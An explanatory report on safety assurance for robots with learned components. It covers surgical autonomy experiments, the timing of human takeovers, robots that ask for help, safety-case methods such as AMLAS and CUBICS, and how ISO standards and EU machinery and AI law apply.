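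SRT-H consists of two learned policies. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the first examines endoscope images every 3 seconds and outputs an instruction in words, either the next of 17 steps or a correction such as "move right arm to the right". The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. The developers trained the system on about 18,000 short demonstrations. Some began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover from it.

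ZME Science reported that the robot made mistakes in the test too, and corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. One video on the project's website, *SRT-H*, shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the first policy redirects it to one.

People still loaded clips and changed tools while the robot paused. The Robot Report notes that the surgical team could also correct it by voice. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, one of the project's leaders, said that the surgeon could always stop the robot and take over. The team ran it "quite slow" so that they could intervene, which is consistent with the needle calculation. The robot took about 41 percent longer than an expert surgeon.

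Eight successes in a row are impressive for such a long task, but they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 percent. The tissue also did not bleed or move with breathing. Because nobody had to take over, the experiment did not test whether a surgeon could have done so in time.

The robot's self-corrections make it harder to judge when to intervene. A surgeon who sees the clip applier reach for both tubes must decide whether to intervene or wait up to 3 seconds for the next instruction. After several harmless corrections in every procedure, the surgeon would probably get used to waiting.

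### From removed organs to live animals

Krieger said in July 2025 that the next step would be tests on live pigs. The gallbladder recordings have since become a public dataset, *ImitateCholec*, which includes the recovery manoeuvres.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul (2026) trained a policy on 849 recordings of a surgeon working with hand-held instruments. They then let it remove the appendix from four live rabbits that were not in the recordings. It succeeded in three, cutting the tissue by electrosurgery, which heats it with an electric current. In the fourth, a conventional program that enforces the arm's joint limits aborted the attempt during the handover to the policy, and the team completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

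The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. The surgeon also told the policy which phase of the operation it was in, because the phase-recognition software agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 percent of the time. The policy could switch on the current only if five conditions were met, including closed jaws and an operator's release. The people involved therefore mostly made decisions before a movement and did not need to intervene quickly. The three completed runs lasted between 15 and 34 seconds, so a 3.9-second handover would have taken about a quarter of the shortest one.

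*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots removing gallbladders from two live pigs. A senior surgeon, rather than a learned policy, controlled the operating robot from a console.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

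| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Plans a procedure for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs whole procedures with minimal intervention | 0 |
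| 5, full autonomy | Operates without a human | 0 |

Researchers do not apply the levels consistently. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone for joint replacements at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* counts such milling as level 4. Kim and colleagues describe SRT-H as having "step-level autonomy", which is not one of the levels.

The cleared robots also provide little experience with learned policies. FDA records mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49, and those two used it for tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the robot's proposed actions or plan before it starts. Catching an unexpected movement halfway through is much harder, so a good record at these levels does not show that surgeons can do it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI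 in human patients.

### One operator and many robots

A surgeon supervises one robot. Factories and laboratories would save little labour with one supervisor per robot, so they want each person to supervise many. The feasible number depends on how often the robots need help and for how long.

*AURA* (2026), a study of a street robot, separately measures the number of takeovers per unit of time and the percentage of time under human control. When people kept control for longer after each takeover, they took over less often but spent more time in control overall. A developer who publishes only one of these figures can therefore make a robot look more independent than it is.

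Comparable measurements for learned policies in working factories and laboratories are hard to find, but the alarm example gives a rough idea. Suppose each robot does one run a minute and the operator needs a minute to check each alarm. With 59 alarms per 1,000 runs, a robot raises about 3.5 an hour. Ten robots would keep the operator busy nearly 60 percent of the time, and new alarms would often have to wait. Reducing failures from 10 to 1 in 1,000 runs would reduce the workload only slightly, because most of the alarms are false. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would cut it by two thirds.

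A robot can wait for a person if it has already reached a safe state. The mobile laboratory robot in *PREVENT* waits for a chemist's permission when it has found a hazard. A factory arm can hold a plastic part for ten minutes, but an arm holding an open vial of tert-butyllithium cannot wait that long. One person can therefore supervise many robots only if each can reach a safe state without help, and the person's job is then mostly to get them working again.

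### Robots that ask before they act

The time pressure largely disappears if the robot asks for help before it moves. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots whose task planner is a language model. The planner lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps the steps whose probability is above a threshold set by conformal prediction. If one step remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

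Suppose a chemist tells a robot to put a vial in the rack, and there are two racks. The planner gives the left rack 48 percent, the right rack 45 percent and everything else 7 percent. Both racks exceed a threshold of 20 percent, so the robot asks the chemist which one to use. If the planner gave the left rack 90 percent, only that rack would exceed the threshold, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

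Developers set the threshold using tasks for which people have marked the right option. If they choose a level of 90 percent, the options kept will include the right one in at least 90 percent of new tasks of the same kind. The method is designed to keep as few options as this allows, so that the robot does not ask for help more often than necessary.

The guarantee is an average over all tasks, including those in which the robot asks for help. Out of 1,000 tasks, the right option may be missing in 100. If all 100 fall among 400 tasks that the robot does without asking, it chooses wrongly in 25 percent of those 400. The guarantee also does not cover a wrong answer from the person or the arm dropping the vial.

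Policies that control movement directly can also trigger a request for help, usually when the outputs of several copies diverge, as in the suturing study by Empleo and colleagues. But the request comes while the arm is moving, so the person again has little time to respond.

### Safeguard or somebody to blame

Supporters of human oversight regard it as the strongest safeguard. A surgeon can respond to a complication that no developer anticipated, without a written specification or a calibrated threshold. When the fourth rabbit operation failed at the handover, people finished it. Krieger wants "always surgeon supervision", with the robot doing parts of the operation for the surgeon. Patients seem to agree. Those interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* all expected the surgeon to be physically present, but they also warned that surgeons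 might rely on the robot too much.

Critics reply that oversight can shift blame to a person who had no real chance to prevent the accident. For example, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds will not take over in time, but an accident report could still record that the driver did not respond. People may also overestimate how much control they have. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, the automation had to intervene during most takeovers, yet most participants believed they had handled the takeovers themselves.

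Lee and colleagues think that giving the surgeon the final decision may be adequate for today's cleared robots but not for more autonomous ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection and gives people the decisions that allow time for thought. It says human control must be "effective rather than nominal".

The critics are right about the needle that reaches a vessel in two seconds, because no training will make a surgeon fast enough to prevent the injury. Their argument is much weaker for a robot that stops by itself and prompts a chemist to choose a vial. A manufacturer that counts a surgeon, operator or chemist as a safeguard should therefore measure how long the whole handover takes with ordinary staff, a normal workload and a realistic number of false alarms. It should compare the slow cases, as well as the average, with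 the time to harm. The robot should also record when control changed hands and what the person was told, so investigators can check after an accident whether the person could have prevented it.

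## Building a safety case and keeping it current

A manufacturer that gives a robot failure scores, filters, monitors and a human supervisor still has to show that together they make the robot safe enough. Engineers do this in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. When a robot has a learned component, some of that evidence can stop being valid if the lighting changes or somebody retrains the component.

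### A person detector in a factory cell

Suppose a robot arm works without a fence, and a network detects nearby people in camera images so that the arm can slow down or stop. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes such a system. Suppose also that a pressure mat on the floor can stop the arm, that someone approaches once an hour, and that the cell may miss at most one approach in a million, which is roughly the limit for performance level d.

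In a safety case for a robot arm, the main claim is that the arm stops before it can hit anyone who approaches. Engineers break this claim down into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. If the detector misses one approach in 500, the safety mat misses one in 2,000, and they miss independently, both miss one approach in a million.

| Claim | Evidence | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|
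| The detector misses at most 1 approach in 500 | 1,497 staged approaches without a miss (95 percent confidence) | Staged approaches may be easier to detect than real ones |
| The mat misses at most 1 approach in 2,000 | The manufacturer's reliability data | People may step over the mat |
| The two miss independently | An analysis of shared causes | A worker leaning in over stacked pallets may be off the mat and half hidden from the camera |
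| The arm stops in time | Measured stopping distances | Somebody may fit a heavier gripper |

The claim that the detector and the mat fail independently has the weakest evidence and the largest effect on the miss rate. If the detector fails whenever the mat does, the cell misses one approach in 2,000, which is 500 times the target.

The breakdown into narrower claims also needs a justification. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a notation in which engineers add a "side-claim" to explain why the narrower claims are enough. In this case the narrower claims are not enough, because none covers a maintenance worker who is already inside the cell when the arm starts.

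Engineers can also change the design to make the claims easier to support. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) proposes using conformal prediction to calculate regions that should contain the person, then passing them to a conventional safety program with proven properties. Engineers then need evidence that the regions contain the person often enough, but do not have to prove anything about the network itself.

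### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a procedure for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to the factory cell.

| Stage | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the component has to meet, given the rest of the system | Miss at most 1 approach in 500, because there is also a mat |
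| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable properties of the model | Detect a person in at least one of any five consecutive images |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and validate the data | Include people who are kneeling, carrying boxes or standing in glare |
| 4. Learning | Create the model and test it during development | Train several networks and compare them |
| 5. Verification | Check the model against its requirements | Test it on images that played no part in training |
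| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the result | Stage approaches with the real camera, computer and arm |

At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template for that part of the argument. If the network fails in glare at stage 5, they may have to collect more images or revise the requirements. This process produces a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking in cars, lists 34 pieces of evidence.

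Translating the requirements is easy to get wrong. In one example, Hawkins and colleagues turn "identify pedestrians" into a rule about the boxes that a detector draws around them. Every box must be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. The rule is precise and testable, but a detector that misses a pedestrian doesn't violate it, because there is no box to measure. Engineers need another requirement to limit misses.

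AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole machine as given, so an error in them carries through all six stages. It is mainly meant for components trained on a fixed set of labelled examples, especially classifiers. A policy trained by imitation also learns from a fixed set, but stage 2 is much harder because several movements may be equally good.

### Weighting errors by how often conditions occur

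Like the failure rate of the arm that drops only brown vials, the detector's miss rate depends on the mix of conditions. Dong and colleagues, several of them at the University of Liverpool, developed a method that takes this into account. They published it in 2021, and it appeared in a journal in 2023. They divide the possible inputs into m small regions and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

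where Opᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall in region i, λᵢ is the chance of an error there, and λ is the overall error rate.

Suppose there are only two regions. In normal light, which prevails 90 percent of the time, the detector misses one approach in 10,000. In glare, it misses one in 100. The overall rate is

0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³,

which is below the limit of one in 500, or 2 × 10⁻³. In winter, when the sun is lower, glare might occur 30 percent of the time. The rate is then

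0.7 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.3 × 10⁻² ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻³,

and the detector no longer meets its requirement.

In practice, nobody can list all the conditions that matter, so Dong and colleagues use very small regions of the input space. They make each region smaller than the shortest distance they have found between two inputs with different right answers, so that one right answer should apply throughout. They use operating data to estimate how often inputs fall in each region, and they test random inputs from the region to estimate its error rate.

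They demonstrated this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 regions. The classifier's error rate was 0.30 percent with all regions weighted equally. Weighting regions by how often inputs fell in them raised it to 0.49 percent, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where errors tend to occur. The published upper bound of 0.4899 percent is suspiciously close to the estimate of 0.4891 percent. With the variance listed beside it, their formula gives a bound of about 0.9 percent. The listed variance may really be a standard deviation, but anyone using the figure in a safety case would need to check.

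For images, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers to estimate how common it is, and test only a random sample of regions around collected images. They applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that recognises objects such as pipes and to a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. Training on adversarial inputs reduced the estimated error rate for the underwater robot but may have raised it for the wheeled robot, because the network's average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81.

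The method rests on seven stated assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that the collected data reflect actual use, although developers often collect equal numbers of common and rare cases. Another is that the network's majority answer is correct in regions with no labelled data. If a detector consistently overlooks crouching workers and nobody has labelled an image of one, the method would count those misses as correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a network performs very badly, and suggest that people label such regions.

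### CUBICS, an estimate that changes with operating data

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) describes a way to update such estimates while a robot is in use. Engineers first divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy night". During operation, the software needs an estimate of the current situation and a record of whether each output was correct. The component can collect this record in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs but controls nothing.

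For each situation, the software counts the successes r and failures s. With the default settings, it calculates

estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Before any data arrive, the estimate is 50 percent and the uncertainty is 1. If the software assigns a probability of 80 percent to normal light and 20 percent to glare, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in normal light and 0.2 to those in glare. It weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall figure, much as Dong and colleagues do.

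Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on road images instead of factory images, using a detector that recognises people and vehicles. The results for people were:

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
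| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

An engineer who relied on the pooled figure would not know that the detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog. The fog result is also highly uncertain, so more tests are needed. Even the clear-day result is far worse than one miss in 500, although many of the missed people may have been distant or partly hidden.

CUBICS depends on recognising the situation correctly. Herd and colleagues found that assigning clear-day results to worse conditions made the estimates for those conditions too optimistic, but they concluded that such mistakes mostly reduce the benefit of separating the situations and do not lead to overconfidence. The factory example suggests that they can lead to overconfidence. Suppose the software always gives 80 percent of the weight to the right lighting condition and 20 percent to the other. With glare 10 percent of the time,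 its estimated miss rate in glare settles at about 3.1 × 10⁻³, less than a third of the true rate. The overall estimate is still correct, but the forecast for 30 percent glare is 1.2 × 10⁻³, when the true figure is 3.1 × 10⁻³. The engineer would therefore wrongly expect the detector to meet its requirement in winter.

A person or another system also has to notice missed detections. In the factory cell, the mat could do this by recording each person who steps on it whom the other sensor has not detected. But it cannot record the cases that cause accidents, in which both sensors miss the person.

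Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations, many of them with hardly any data. Old observations keep their full weight even if the component's performance has since drifted. The overall figure also leaves out any situation nobody has thought of.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

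Some claims in a safety case may rest on a proof, and therefore on its assumptions. As part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues proposed giving each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds. Software would then combine these estimates into a single confidence that the proof still applies (*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*).

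Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof makes six assumptions: the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers, it moves as the model predicts, its errors in locating the pipeline and in measuring the distance to obstacles are limited, it misses no obstacles, and it reports none that do not exist.

Only some of the six assumptions matter at any one time. When the vehicle reports no obstacle, a missed obstacle could cause a collision, but an error in measuring distance is irrelevant. When it reports an obstacle, the accuracy of the measured distance matters instead. (The published formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles, contrary to the explanation in the text.) Leaving out irrelevant assumptions keeps the combined confidence from being needlessly low.

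Combining the probabilities requires knowing how the assumptions depend on each other. If a proof needs two assumptions, each with a 90 percent chance of holding, the probability that both hold is 81 percent if they are independent. Without any information about dependence, it could be anywhere from 80 to 90 percent, a fairly narrow range. The range is proportionally much wider when safety requires only one of two safeguards to work, as with the detector and the mat. The chance that both miss is one in a million if they are independent, but it could be anything from zero to one in 2,000 if their dependence is unknown.

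Ruchkin and colleagues point out that assumptions about the same component are nearly always correlated, so they want to monitor those assumptions together. For instance, murky water can make an underwater vehicle both miss obstacles and misjudge distances.

In a follow-up, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of combining the confidences of two monitors. They measured the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the system was safe. For a simulated car climbing a hill, the gap was 0.129 when they multiplied the two confidences, compared with 0.285 and 0.241 for the separate monitors. For an underwater vehicle, multiplying gave 0.107, only slightly below the better monitor's 0.111.

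Their error bounds for multiplication require the two assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. They say this was approximately true in their tests, and that treating the assumptions as independent is cautious unless both fail for a shared reason. Many things in a factory could make both fail, such as dust on a lens or a knocked tripod. A gap of 0.129 also means that the stated confidence was wrong by about 13 percentage points on average. This may be accurate enough to decide when a backup controller should take over, but it cannot support a claim about one approach in a million.

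### What to recheck after replacing a component

If the factory retrains its person detector, engineers can reuse the parts of the safety case that cover the mat's reliability and how often glare occurs. The arm's stopping distance is unchanged unless the new detector responds more slowly. But engineers have to repeat the 1,497 staged approaches, restart the counts of successes and failures, and look again for causes that could make both the detector and the mat fail.

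Qin and colleagues propose four checks before a robot uses a new version of a component:

- Interface: whether the rest of the software can still use it, for example because it reports distances in the same units.
- Policy: whether the existing safety rules cover everything it can do.
- Behaviour: whether it retries more often, takes longer or produces more anomalies.
- Recovery: whether the robot can still stop safely or return to the old version.

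The new version then runs in isolation, and afterwards alongside the old version without controlling the robot. If it passes, it takes over under observation. The software restores the old version if problems appear.

The recovery check can catch faults that a monitor of individual movements would miss. In one example, a new grasping component succeeds more often but grips 40 percent harder and skips an alignment check. The monitor permits every movement because the force is within the limit and the alignment check is optional. But the procedure for restoring the old version relies on that alignment check.

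Qin and colleagues tested the process on a simulated arm with 18 harmless updates and 24 deliberately faulty ones. The initial checks accepted all the harmless updates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. In a longer test with six rounds of updates, repeated 15 times, the full process activated no unsafe version. When new versions took over immediately, 60 percent of activations in the final round were unsafe. Running the new version alongside the old one revealed 40 percent of the regressions they detected.

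The process had a lower task success rate in the final round than immediate replacement (67.4 versus 72.9 percent), though this difference could be due to chance. In another test, the process blocked every faulty update but apparently also rejected 54 to 64 percent of the harmless ones. The paper labels this figure a false-accept rate but describes it as rejections. Restoring the old version worked in only 79.6 percent of attempts, so a factory needs a separate way to stop the arm safely when a rollback fails.

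### Confirmation bias and false precision

Critics argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to show that the cell is safe may test the detector on approaches it handles well, accept the mat manufacturer's figures, and stop looking for problems once every claim has some evidence.

Defenders reply that the engineer would make the same assumptions without a safety case, but nobody else would see them. Once "the two miss independently" is written down, a reviewer can ask about the pallets. Some engineers also record possible counterarguments, known as defeaters, next to the claims they could undermine. The defenders' reply is a good one if someone tries to refute the argument. A safety case examined only by the people who wrote it deserves much less trust than one that a separate team has spent a week trying to break.

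A reviewer may still overlook a missing claim, such as one about the maintenance worker. Dong and colleagues therefore begin with a hazard analysis, in which a team applies prompts such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to each signal in the system. In the factory cell, "too late" would lead the team to ask whether a correct detection could reach the arm only after the arm had hit someone. This analysis makes engineers look for failures before they argue that the system is safe, but its success depends on what the team knows about the machine.

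The charge of false precision is harder to answer. The figure of one in a million is calculated from two estimates and an assumption that could make it wrong by a factor of 500, yet it looks like a measurement. Herd and colleagues try to avoid this problem by reporting the uncertainty with each estimate. Their overall detection rate for people is 65.3 percent, the same as the pooled rate, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large. This uncertainty covers only the shortage of data in known situations. Where data are scarce, the estimate also depends on the starting assumption. For fog, it rises from 21.7 to 28.3 percent as that assumption goes from pessimistic to optimistic.

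Herd and colleagues note that industry currently neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for a whole system. Engineers calculate figures for selected components and rely on qualitative reasoning for the rest. That seems sensible, because the figures are more trustworthy as comparisons than as absolute rates. In the factory example, raising glare from 10 to 30 percent nearly triples the misses, even if both error rates are wrong by the same factor. The manufacturer can therefore justify fitting a blind to the window even if it cannot defend the figure of one in a million.

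## What standards and law require

Before selling a robot in the European Union, a manufacturer must show that the robot meets legal safety requirements, usually by following standards. Once the European Commission has listed a standard as "harmonised" with a law, authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European law now explicitly regulates some learned components, but no harmonised machinery standard explains how to show that a learned component is safe.

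### Factory robots under ISO 10218

The current edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for factory robots, dates from February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation in a cell. Part 1 calls for fairly traditional evidence. Manufacturers show that functions such as the protective stop reach the required performance level, and they measure how long the robot takes to stop and how far it moves before stopping. For one class of robot, they also measure the greatest force the arm can exert.

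Part 1 does not mention machine learning in its section headings or list of main changes, and none of the standards it incorporates is about AI. Manufacturers can still apply the standard to an arm with a learned policy if a conventional scanner and stop protect the people nearby. The policy replaces the program that tells the arm what to do, and the safety functions have to work whatever that program commands. The standard helps much less when a network detects the people, because the performance level calculation does not count a missed worker as a failure.

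The United States has no approval procedure for factory robots. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, enforces employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious hazards, and the robot industry uses a national version of ISO 10218 as its benchmark.

### AI inside or outside the safety function

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on safety functions. The right-hand column applies these levels to a factory arm.

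| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety-related system | A network detects people and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A network checks whether the scanner window is dirty |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the system; the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automated decisions | A program proposes settings for the stop |
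| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned policy changes how often the stop has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A network inspects finished parts on another computer |

A learned policy often belongs at level C rather than level D, even when a certified stop protects people, because the policy determines how often the arm needs stopping. Suppose the stop fails one time in a million. If the arm comes too close to someone once an hour, there are 10⁻⁶ unprotected approaches per hour, roughly the limit for performance level d. If a retrained policy takes shorter routes and comes too close ten times an hour, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵, even though the stop hasn't changed.

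TR 5469 also divides AI technologies into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties, and class III covers technology for which they cannot identify such methods. The methods in the report include supervision that keeps a system within safe limits, redundancy, and statistical evaluation, so they cover most techniques for supervising robots. But the report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product against it.

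Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 will set requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI systems, and for the use of AI in developing safety functions. Part 3 will give examples. The latest step listed in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the project record for Part 3, is the close of comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. A draft at that stage normally needs at least one more ballot, so manufacturers probably cannot count on the complete specification before 2027.

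### Outside assessment from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A European Parliament summary still gives the original date, 14 January, which the EU later corrected.

Manufacturers assess most machines, including ordinary robot arms, themselves. For a short list of products, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The list includes components that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such a system built in, but the notified body then assesses only that system. The manufacturer can have the body examine the design, the company's whole quality system, or each machine.

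The Machinery Regulation lists requirements that the manufacturer must meet, starting with a risk assessment, but sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Its safety software must be able to record data on its safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

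Engineers can meet the movement-space requirement with conventional position limits or a safety filter. Keeping the robot to its defined task is harder. Fei and colleagues found that some policies carry out a familiar task when instructed to do a different one, and a position limit does not detect this.

Manufacturers must also reduce operators' fatigue and stress by, among other things, avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A safety case that relies on somebody watching a robot for weeks until it fails may therefore conflict with the law as well as with research on attention.

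The rules on later changes do not clearly cover retraining. A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Suppose a factory retrains its person detector and unknowingly doubles the number of workers it misses. The risk has increased, but it is unclear whether the change counts as substantial if nobody has concluded that the cell needs another guard.

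### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most learned components stop changing before they leave the developer, so manufacturers need to know whether the term covers these components.

The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the law applies to behaviour that came from learning and is hard to predict, whether or not the learning continues after the sale. A frozen network that detects people would therefore need outside assessment. Intertek sells AI assurance services and would gain from this reading, but the argument has some force. The law separately forbids machines to change their own settings or rules where this could be dangerous. Under that restriction, few manufacturers will sell a safety component that keeps learning, so a reading that covered only such components would apply to almost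 no products.

On the text alone, the narrow reading seems somewhat stronger. If every product of machine learning were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches". The requirements for risk assessment also refer to hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which describes change after the sale. The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered AI systems ensuring safety functions in general, so the legislators replaced a broad category with a more specific one.

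The practical difference depends on how the manufacturer sells the detector.

| Frozen network that detects people | If frozen models count | If only models that keep learning count |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a protective device | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Built into the manufacturer's own robot cell | Notified body, for the detector only | Probably the manufacturer's own assessment |

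The dispute hardly matters yet for detectors sold separately. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers can assess them without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from the French body for occupational risks, no such standards are available for AI, so detectors that use it currently need a notified body. The dispute matters most for a company that trains a detector and builds it into its own robot cell, because on the narrow reading no outsider has to examine the detector.

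The Commission is preparing a guide that may take a position. A November 2025 progress report, *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025), described a 41-member subgroup on AI safety functions and software, with draft texts due on 12 January 2026. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026 by the compliance-software company IBF Solutions, reports that the Commission's expert group had approved four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, but that the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI. The Commission's guide will not be binding, so a court could still decide otherwise.

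### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would have added a second set of duties for the same safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026, when it entered into force and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Manufacturers of products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while only a few provisions, mainly on classification, testing in real conditions and later reviews, apply to products under Section B.

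The Commission must now write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, under which the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act, but these are also late.

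For about 18 months from January 2027, manufacturers will work under the general machinery requirements and the few provisions on self-evolving behaviour, possibly without the detailed AI rules. The dispute over frozen models also affects those later rules. They will cover only AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and the classification of a safety component depends on whether the product requires third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a robot cell does not require that assessment, the requirements due in 2028 may not cover it either.

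The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks, and the preamble excludes systems that serve solely for automation or performance. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. The boundary is therefore not entirely clear for a learned policy that moves parts, which seems to have no safety function but could endanger a worker if it fails and swings an arm into them.

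### Hospital robots

ISO 10218 excludes medical and healthcare robots, as well as service robots in places open to the public. A hospital delivery robot is therefore outside the standard, but as a machine it still has to comply with the Machinery Regulation. A surgical robot is a medical device, so its manufacturer has to provide clinical evidence and a documented risk management process.

Most medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971 to manage risk. They list the hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks they consider unacceptable, and keep collecting information after the sale. The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so manufacturers set their own criteria and have to defend them to the assessor.

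ISO/TS 24971-2, published in 2026, gives guidance on applying this process to machine learning. For a network that marks blood vessels, the hazards would include training scans from too few patients with unusual anatomy, and a drop in accuracy after the hospital buys a new endoscope. The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI. This probably excludes vision-language-action models, which developers usually build on large language models. It might also exclude the diffusion policies that Empleo and colleagues used for suturing, because these generate movements from random numbers. The exclusion was presumably aimed at systems that produce text and images, though. A manufacturer can still apply ISO 14971 to these policies, but without guidance written for them.

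In the United States, learned functions go through the FDA's ordinary routes for medical devices. For 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through a De Novo request. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence of safety and effectiveness. A policy that cuts tissue by itself would be hard to present as equivalent to a robot that only follows the surgeon's hands. Its developer would also normally need the FDA's permission before testing it on patients.

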